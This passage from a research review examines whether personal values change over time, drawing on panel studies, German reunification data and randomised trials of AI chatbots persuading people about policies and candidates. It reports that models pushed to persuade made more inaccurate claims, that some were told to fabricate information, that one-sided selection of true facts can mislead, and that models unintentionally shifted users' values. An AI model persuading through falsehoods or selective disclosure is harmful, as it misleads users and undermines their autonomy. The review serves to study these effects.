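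Values also shift before adulthood. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, questioned 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. On average, the students came to care more about having power over other people and about protecting nature. These two values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Within one person, values on opposite sides tend to move in opposite directions, so the two rises may have come from different students. *The Structure of Value Change* reports this tendency in four longitudinal studies that differed in country, language, questionnaire and length. Random answering errors would not produce it, but a passing mood might. For example, a worrying month could lead someone to rate everything on the conservation side a little higher.

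Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. The strongest personality traits were no more stable than the middling ones, and often slightly less so. This makes it less likely that important values seemed stable only because people who gave the top rating had no room to go higher. If the pattern holds, it should be easier to persuade people to change the values they care little about.

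People drop out of panels like these, and those who leave may be the ones whose lives and values are changing most. *Ethics-Relevant Values*, a study of 864 American adults, still had 570 of them at its fourth yearly round. Long panels are also limited by their old questions. One large Dutch panel has used Rokeach's list of values since 2008, so *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* had to build Schwartz's values from Rokeach's items.

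### Lasting change or a return to baseline

Suppose people's answers in two rounds of a survey correlate at 0.6. Their values may not have changed, and a noisy questionnaire may have made each person's answers vary around a fixed level. Or the questionnaire may be accurate and their values may have changed. A third round can distinguish these explanations. If the variation is only noise, the first and third rounds should also correlate at 0.6. If the changes last and accumulate, that correlation should fall to about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

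The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea. They compared two models of how a person arrives at her answer $y_t$ in round $t$:

$$\text{Active updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{Settled dispositions: } y_t = U + v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is whatever is new at the time, such as a headline or a conversation, and $U$ is the person's baseline. Under active updating, the new influence becomes part of her starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, it has no effect on later answers. To tell the two apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each third answer from the first two:

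$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\left[\varphi\, y_2 + (1 - \varphi)\, y_1\right]$$

Suppose a woman is asked whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as any other mother, and she answers 2 on a four-point scale in 2006 and 4 in 2008. If we ignore $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which adjust everybody's forecast in the same way, the active updating model predicts that she will answer 4 again in 2010, because she has changed her mind ($\varphi = 1$). On the settled model, her two answers are equally good clues to her baseline, so $\varphi = 0.5$ and the best forecast is 3.

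They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The questions covered topics including politics, free speech, race, gender roles and churchgoing. About 40 per cent showed no sign of active updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people.

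Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and active updating in 16 per cent, with no clear difference in the rest. Active updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars, or had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun that someone buys does stay in the house until they get rid of it.

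The updating model fit better in 50 per cent of cases for religious behaviour and 41 per cent for social behaviour, while the settled model fit better in about 90 per cent of cases for questions on gender and social trust. If people go to church or to a bar to serve some broader aim, this difference between behaviour and opinion is roughly what the weak form of the fixed-values thesis predicts. But many of the settled items are opinions about particular policies, which are closer to preferences than to basic values. Those opinions also seem to return to a baseline over a few years, so it would be wrong to conclude that values are fixed while preferences move freely.

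Settled values can still change. Vaisey and Kiley point out that their method can detect whether anyone in a panel changed permanently, but not how many people did. Each panel also lasted only about four years, so it could easily miss a slow drift over twenty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, disputes the conclusion that lasting change is rare after the formative years, and cites growing evidence that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to the habit of testing whether people change at all, when it is more useful to measure how much they change.

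### Two Germanies, then one

People choose many of their circumstances, which makes it hard to know how circumstances affect them. Someone who moves to a city may already have wanted a freer life. So economists look for changes that people did not choose, and the division of Germany looked like one. East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990 and then, almost overnight, under West Germany's institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used the division to test whether a political system changes what its citizens want.

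In 1997 and 2002, members of a German household panel said who they thought should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or raising a family. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to choose "only the state" or "mostly the state" than West Germans with similar incomes, education, jobs and families. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that pace it would close about 20 to 40 years after reunification.

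A gap like this can narrow because old people die and young ones replace them, or because individuals change. Among people who answered in both years, the gap narrowed about two thirds as much as it did in the full sample, so most of the narrowing came from individuals who changed.

The gap then narrowed more slowly. When the panel repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, a gap only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the narrowing after 2002 was too small to distinguish from chance. By then the gap was closing mainly because younger generations were replacing older ones, and even that did not remove it entirely. On some questions, young people born after East Germany ceased to exist leaned further towards the state than their peers if their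 parents had lived there.

These answers are preferences between ways of paying for welfare, so the gap need not reflect different values. Part of it is self-interest. Eastern states were poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, and these transfers account for about a quarter of the gap. Beliefs probably matter too. East Germans were much more likely to agree that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life. Two people may care equally about the poor, but the one who blames poverty on society will want the state to do more than the one who blames it on laziness. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the rest of the gap to a change in "intrinsic preferences", but they did not measure basic values, so some of it could come from beliefs the survey did not cover.

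Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, doubt that the division was a clean experiment at all. The Allies drew the border along existing state and provincial boundaries, and the two sides already differed:

| | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
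| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |

About a fifth of the East German population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left wanted a smaller role for the state than native West Germans did. Their departure would have left the East more favourable to the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated the objection about migration. One of their answers is that the gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 but 21 to 49 points among those born by 1930, as one would expect if years under communism mattered. However, the oldest group also had the best chance to leave before 1961, so selective migration may explain part of that pattern. Their better answer is that the gap narrowed among people who answered the survey twice, which would not have happened if it came only from who stayed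 and who left and nobody's preferences changed. So the evidence that preferences respond to a change of system is stronger than any estimate of how much 45 years of communism changed them.

East Germans who moved to the West after reunification made up 7 per cent of the East Germans in the sample. The gap between their views and those of West Germans was less than half as large as the gap for East Germans who had stayed. The survey doesn't show whether living among West Germans changed their views or they moved because they already thought more like West Germans. But all the narrowing of the gap between East and West Germans from 1997 to 2002 came from those who had stayed in the East, so people did not have to live among West Germans for their preferences to change.

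### The same moral choice, six to ten times

Changes within days raise a different problem, because hardly anyone's circumstances change in that time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive the one available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a new layout each time so that people would not remember them. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, in which case the study understates how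 much answers vary.

When people were shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, on average 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers went against their usual choice. The figure was lowest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and higher when the features conflicted. People were also less consistent if they weighed many features or took longer to decide. Carelessness alone would not explain this, since careless people would tend to answer quickly.

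Keswani and colleagues then tried to distinguish noise from revised judgement. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical rule that gave a weight to each feature, and compared the rules across sessions. They split people at the median on how steady their answers were and on how steady their rules were.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
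|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature they cared about most |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Went on weighing many features but changed their weights considerably |

Because the splits are at the median, the sizes of the groups don't show how common noise or revision is. The unsteady people whose rules stayed steady seem to fit Kiley and Vaisey's settled model best, in which answers vary as noise around a baseline. The people who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what they thought mattered, or may have got tired and taken a shortcut. Those with shifting weights may have been reconsidering, or answering partly at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish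 these explanations using choices alone, even if they collect them repeatedly, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

If a person goes against her usual answer 20 per cent of the time on a certain kind of case, an AI system trained on a single round of her answers has a one in five chance of learning the answer she usually rejects. Even if it learns her usual answer, it will disagree with a fifth of her later answers. Keswani and colleagues found errors of this sort when they trained a small neural network on each person's own choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unsteady answers and shifting rules than for people who were steady on both. In most of the tests, the errors for the unsteady group also grew as the number of questions between training and prediction increased.

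Collecting more answers helps if the variation is noise, because the errors average out. If the person has changed her mind, averaging her old and new answers produces a view she may never have held. Giving more weight to recent answers solves that problem but makes the system more sensitive to a recent answer she gave while tired. The study used invented patients and members of the public, so doctors making real decisions might answer more consistently.

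### Expecting to stay the same

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives a reason not to trust people's feeling that their deepest aims are settled over what questionnaires show. The researchers asked some people how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds. The two should match if both groups are right, but people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

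Quoidbach and colleagues asked 2,717 adults to rate ten of Schwartz's values. Those looking ahead expected less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the same decade of life. The difference was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50. The result was the same when 7,130 adults answered about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holidays and hobby. In a smaller experiment, people also overpaid for the chance to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The researchers call this the end of history illusion, because people of every age seem to think that they have only just become the person they will remain.

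Nobody observed the change, and Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, objected in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that the older group may simply have exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this for personality with a separate panel of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, agreement between the panel's two tests was 0.52. People's memories of their past selves implied 0.51 and their predictions implied 0.65, so the error was in the predictions. The test about best friends also helps, since few people misremember who their best friend was.

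The study has no such panel check for values, and its participants, about four fifths of them women, came through a television programme's website. The illusion is therefore less certain for values than for personality, but the evidence is still enough to undermine the argument that a person's values won't change because she feels sure they won't. Somebody who says at 38 that her values will never change may well have said the same at 28, and if she looks back she will probably admit that they have changed since then.

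### What a survey can't pick up

Panel surveys record people's answers but rarely what they heard between interviews. Even the German case, which comes closest to an experiment, combines several influences. The East German state ran the schools, the press and television, and it also provided secure incomes and cradle-to-grave care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list both indoctrination and getting used to an all-providing state among the ways communism may have affected people, but their data can't separate the two, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of persuasion alone.

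Averages would also fail to show the effect of a persuader who tailors his messages, as Pat's broker did. If he made half the public care more about security and the other half care less by the same amount, the average would not change. Rank-order correlations would fall, but careless answers also lower them.

The low rate of lasting change in the American panels reflects the influences people met between 2006 and 2014, mostly news, friends, family and advertising. Vaisey and Kiley concluded that events that permanently change attitudes are rare and mostly large and public. Hardly anyone in those years spent an hour a day talking privately to a system that remembered their last conversation, so the panels contain almost no evidence about the effects of doing so.

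## Experiments in which AI argues about policies and candidates

Since late 2024, researchers have run large randomised trials of political persuasion by AI. Each participant has a private text conversation with an AI model instructed to argue for a policy or a candidate, and gives their opinion before and afterwards. Most of these opinions are preferences, such as whether the American minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

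### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one political issue, from 0 to 100, and then talked to one of 19 models. The researchers had told the model to argue for one of 707 positions, which were balanced between left and right and covered subjects from housing to national security. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the same statements again, as did a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

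On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved people only 6 or 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| What changed | Effect before, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
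| Ten times more computing power in a model's main training | 10.6 | 1.6 (a projection) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

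Post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did, raising it by up to 51 per cent. One method resembles the training on human feedback described earlier, but is aimed at persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

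The instructions given to the model changed how persuasive it was by up to 27 per cent. Telling it to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use moral reframing worked less well than that basic instruction. This doesn't contradict Feinberg and Willer, who compared arguments that appealed to the reader's own values with arguments that appealed to somebody else's. Hackenburg and colleagues compared moral reframing with whatever the model would have said anyway, which probably included some moral appeals already.

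Giving the models more information about the person helped very little. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others also had details such as age, education and party, but no version gained more than 1 point. In theory, tailoring a message to each person should help more than that. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that tailoring works only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and some researchers dispute that they do. The small gain supports those researchers, but the test did not quite compare tailoring with no tailoring, because a chatbot that knows nothing about a person beforehand still answers what she types. Some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message may therefore come from tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found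 neither targeted nor interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Three elections and a ballot question

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments during election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people marked their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then marked the scale again. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's 2025 presidential election.

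The gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures are not directly comparable with the British ones, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured against a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The gap adds together the shifts of two groups that moved in opposite directions, so if both chatbots were equally effective, each moved its listeners by half the gap.

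In the American experiment, the chatbots mostly persuaded people who had started on the other side. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Each chatbot also raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points, but had no detectable effect on turnout intentions among the other candidate's supporters. The pattern was less consistent in Canada and Poland.

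Americans may have moved less because they already knew a great deal about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information shifted voters more when they knew less about a candidate. Bayes's rule also predicts this, since one more fact changes little for someone who already knows hundreds. Results from Massachusetts fit too. Lin and colleagues asked about 500 people there about a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, which few voters had probably thought much about. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour ended up 15 points more supportive than a control group. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot in favour and those who talked to one against ended up 23 points apart.

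Lin and colleagues also told some of the chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. The gap fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Removing the personalised arguments in Poland made no significant difference.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. An effect on a vote months later is very different from an effect on a questionnaire minutes later, so Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment.

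In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants talked to one of four AI models that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement for the same policy, or an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the models raised it by 20.3. The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a fault left the advertisement's page blank. The models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisement, an adjusted figure from an earlier experiment.

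The models typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation, several times what fits in a one-minute advertisement. The result therefore shows that a conversation has a larger effect per person than an advertisement, though not necessarily per minute. A campaign also has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot, whereas it can show an advertisement to people who didn't ask for it.

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people, in which each model argued against the participant's existing view. Each of the four models followed either a simple instruction to persuade or the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in Britain. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the model's side.

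| Model | Simple instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The fall for GPT-5 is more credible because the earlier GPT-4.1 showed a similar fall in August, from 17.1 to 12.7, in a larger sample. So asking for more facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive, at least when it can already choose its own arguments.

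Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people's views moved. Urging them to act, such as by calling their state representative, had the strongest association. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has begun to agree with it, so the ratings don't establish that urging action persuades people.

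### A study in which people barely moved

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 266 Americans to rate their view on one of 50 controversial topics. Some then debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could look the subject up online. On a five-point scale, ratings changed by an average of 0.75 in the control group, 0.87 among those who talked to a standard chatbot and 0.93 among those whose chatbot had personal details about them. The differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

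After the conversation, the model's own rating of the topic had moved by 1.2 points in the standard version and 1.5 in the personalised one, mostly towards the participant. The distance between person and model fell by about half.

The standard chatbot's advantage over the written statement, about 0.12 on a five-point scale after adjusting for topic, is equivalent to 3 points out of 100, because the scale has four steps. This is close to the British results, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation beat a written message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Jiang and colleagues may have found the same effect but had far too few participants to confirm it. The comparison is rough because their measure counted movement away from the chatbot's position the same as movement towards it.

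The change in the model's position matters more for ordinary use. GPT-4o began by arguing the other side and usually ended nearer the middle, so participants faced less opposition as the conversation went on. A campaign could try to prevent this with stronger instructions or further training. But when someone discusses politics with an ordinary assistant, there may be nothing to stop it from drifting towards what she already thinks. Her rating might then stay the same, though she could become more confident in it, as the simulated woman who worried about vaccines did.

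### Why the sizes differ

Much of the disagreement between these trials comes from what each one compared.

| Trial | Compared with | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 9.4 on average |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | A chatbot for the rival candidate | Preference between candidates, 0 to 100 | 2.9 to 10.0 |
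| Chen and colleagues, November 2025 | An unrelated video or similar | Share of people on the model's side | 11.8 to 18.7, depending on the model |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reading an opposing statement | Change in either direction, five-point scale | 0.12 to 0.18, not significant |

The share of people on one side can change much more than their average opinion. If a fifth of participants sit just below the midpoint of a scale, a shift of a few points may move all of them above it, raising the share in favour by 20 percentage points. Measuring shares makes sense for votes, but a large change in the share doesn't mean that anybody's mind changed dramatically.

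The results also depend partly on which issues were tested. Chen and colleagues tested two, so their findings reflect how open Americans were to arguments about those issues in 2025. They found larger effects when the models argued for the more liberal position, but couldn't tell whether this was because of the models, the issues or the people who had held the conservative view. The British average covers 707 issues, so no single one can influence it much, but it doesn't show how effects differed between subjects people had argued about for years and subjects that were new to them.

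All these settings were also more favourable to the persuader than real life. Researchers paid the participants, who talked to a single advocate without distractions. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more cautious, but their views still shifted. Nobody talked to both candidates' chatbots, whereas in a campaign the chatbots would compete with each other and with friends and news, and people might lose interest. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense conversations about politics outside a paid survey. However, the models in these trials all date from 2025 or earlier, so today's may well be more persuasive.

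### A month later

In the British trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, compared with about a third in the American election experiment.

Lin and colleagues calculated the American persistence figure of 34 per cent by relating each person's change immediately after the conversation to the same person's change more than a month later. The figure means that someone who had moved 10 points was typically still 3.4 points from where she started. About 16 per cent of participants didn't return, and if all of them had gone back to their original opinion, the figure would be 25 per cent. A simpler test is to compare the preferences of people who had talked to opposing chatbots. These still differed by about a quarter of the original 2.9-point gap, or less than one point, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that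 this comparison has too little statistical power to detect such a small remainder. That is reasonable, but the evidence for persistence in this experiment is still weaker than the 34 per cent figure suggests.

The longest follow-up comes from a master's thesis. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, had Americans discuss the legal sale of kidneys with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older model. The chatbot argued from overall benefit, from moral duty, from emotion or by telling a story. All four approaches changed attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a measurable effect on their own, but the four groups taken together still showed a change in attitudes after eighteen weeks. By then only 350 of the original 632 people were still answering, and they may differ from those who left.

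These changes in opinion faded faster than the changes Rokeach reported in students' rankings of equality and freedom, which he could still measure after seventeen months. The weak form of the fixed-values thesis would predict the opposite. But the studies involved different people, methods and decades, and Rokeach's students had a reason to reconsider themselves as well as an issue.

### Accurate claims, false claims and omissions

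In the British trials, people tended to move about 0.3 points further for each extra checkable claim a model made. With the fact-heavy instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, so the model made a claim about every 20 seconds, faster than anybody could check them.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. Under the fact-heavy instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Conversations that used the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved people 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims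 on average, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore had roughly seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones, compared with one and five in the average conversation.

AI probably doesn't need false claims to persuade people, but it makes more of them when it is pushed to produce as many claims as it can. Across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. Training a model to copy earlier successful conversations also made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. Science News' summary of its article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie, but the evidence for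 this is weaker than it sounds. Hackenburg and colleagues did tell one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary fact-heavy instruction. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions were nearly the same.

A model could also persuade with claims that are all true, which is the possibility that matters most for selective disclosure. A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time can't detect this, because each point in a one-sided list can be accurate. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Trump explained a proposal to tax unrealised capital gains and contrasted it with Trump's policies. The AI fact-checker gave the passage 95 out of 100, while noting that it stressed the proposal's drawbacks and made Trump's approach look better. None of these trials compared a one-sided selection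 of true facts with a balanced one, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect came from what the models left out.

Vargiu and Nai report that, across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, though they were instructed to be truthful. A voter who talked to both to be fair would therefore not have heard equally reliable arguments.

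### Beliefs, preferences or values

Suppose a chatbot argues that Ruth's city should close its centre to cars and cites a figure for deaths from traffic fumes. Her agreement then rises from 40 to 50. Like her move to the train, the rise could come from a new belief, a passing change in salience or a change in her values.

Other results from these trials support the view that the AI changed people's beliefs rather than their values. Forbidding it to use facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and Poland, and people's views shifted most on questions they probably knew least about. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a model worse at everything, so the drop may not be due only to the missing facts. But their own experiments don't suggest that values changed instead.

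The most informative evidence comes from Massachusetts, because Lin and colleagues also asked about related issues that the chatbots were not told to argue about. The table gives shifts in points, and positive numbers mean more support for legalisation.

| Attitude to legalising | Strong opponents, after a chatbot in favour | No strong view, chatbot in favour against chatbot opposed | Strong supporters, after a chatbot opposed |
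|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics, in the ballot question | 14.8 | 22.7 | −5.6 |
| Psychedelics in general | 17.2 | 16.1 | −5.1 |
| Drugs in general | 7.6 | 8.9 | −4.1 |
| Synthetic drugs | 3.1 (not significant) | 5.3 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Cannabis | −1.3 (not significant) | 2.6 (not significant) | 1.7 (not significant) |

If the conversations had made people care more about personal freedom, or less about security, their views on cannabis should have shifted too. They didn't, so people more likely learned, or thought they had learned, something about psychedelics. This isn't conclusive, because cannabis has been legal in Massachusetts since 2016 and opinions about it may be too settled for a small change in values to show. The shift in views on drugs in general is also harder to explain by beliefs about psychedelics alone, unless people had psychedelics in mind when they answered.

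It is less clear whether conversations with AI about candidates also change broader political feelings. In the United States, the conversations didn't measurably change how warmly people felt about Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, feelings about the parties shifted by 2 to 4 points, and in Poland, feelings about a candidate's voters shifted by about 5. But candidate preferences also moved much less in the United States. If feelings about the parties there had moved in the same proportion to candidate preferences as in Canada, the change would have been about 1 point, close to the smallest that experiment could detect. Feelings about a party are broader than a preference between two people, but they are not basic values.

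On this evidence, the trials mostly changed derived preferences. Their results are compatible with the fixed-values thesis but do not test it, because the trials, unlike some smaller experiments, did not measure value priorities.

Even if only beliefs changed, people may not be able to correct the result. In the American experiment, remembering something from the conversation made no significant difference to how much of participants' change lasted. Sheen likewise found that a vivid memory of talking to the chatbot predicted attitude change, while an accurate memory of its argument did not. People often keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. Suppose Ruth still wants the centre closed to cars a month later but has forgotten the figure about fumes that convinced her. If she then reads that the figure was wrong, she has no reason to connect the correction with her opinion, and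 she will probably keep the opinion.

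## Experiments in which AI conversation touches people's values

Three other experiments bear more directly on people's value priorities than the political trials do. In one, people answered Schwartz's values questionnaire before and after talking to an AI model. In another, participants judged wrongdoing. In the third, participants chose a level of defence spending after a chatbot had appealed to thrift.

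### Ten minutes with a "thinking partner"

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three dilemmas posted on Reddit, each of which set the writer's own interests against other people's. One writer had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Another, who cared for a younger sibling, had just signed a tenancy agreement two hours away.

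Participants went through three rounds. In each, they read a new dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered a different 19 of the 57 questions in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively for up to ten minutes, while a control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The models' instructions, which did not mention values, were to help participants think, never recommend an action, and leave the decision to them.

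The main outcome was a personal-focus score:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

Here $O$ is openness to change, $E$ self-enhancement, $C$ conservation and $T$ self-transcendence, each relative to the person's own average rating. The weights are the numbers of questions. A positive score means the person gives more importance to values that serve her own interests than to those that govern her relations with others.

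In the first round, all four groups leaned slightly towards the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the score had risen by 0.43 points more than in the control group for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, on a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 6 (standardised effects *d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). These effects are about as large as those of the half-hour Israeli exercise designed to make students care more about helping others, although the models were not instructed to change anything.

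Nearly all the change was in self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement and rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Scores for self-transcendence, or concern for others, fell, but mostly because scores are relative to each person's average, so rating some values higher lowers the scores for the rest. The raw ratings for self-transcendence fell by between 0.01 and 0.20.

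By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the three AI groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The AI groups had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group had risen by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from people who had never talked to a model. Perhaps three dilemmas in a row about personal ambition and duty shifted everyone a little.

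Rahman and colleagues compare the result to a compass needle that a magnet briefly deflects. It also fits Dietrich and List's theory of salience well, since the conversation brought ambition to mind and the next task displaced it. On that reading, the study supports the weak form of the fixed-values thesis and shows that a single questionnaire straight after the chat would have been misleading, because its results would have looked like evidence of changed values.

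It is less clear why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that commercial models lean towards the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which put more weight on achievement and autonomy. This is plausible, but they did not measure which values the models' replies stressed. The groups who talked to a model also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round, so extra time to think may account for some of the difference. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how far they moved.

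A shift in values that lasts ten minutes can still matter if the person makes a decision in that time. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a job offer, and the conversation leads them to give ambition more weight than usual. If they accept the offer before the effect wears off, they still have the contract afterwards.

### Eight misdeeds, rated three times

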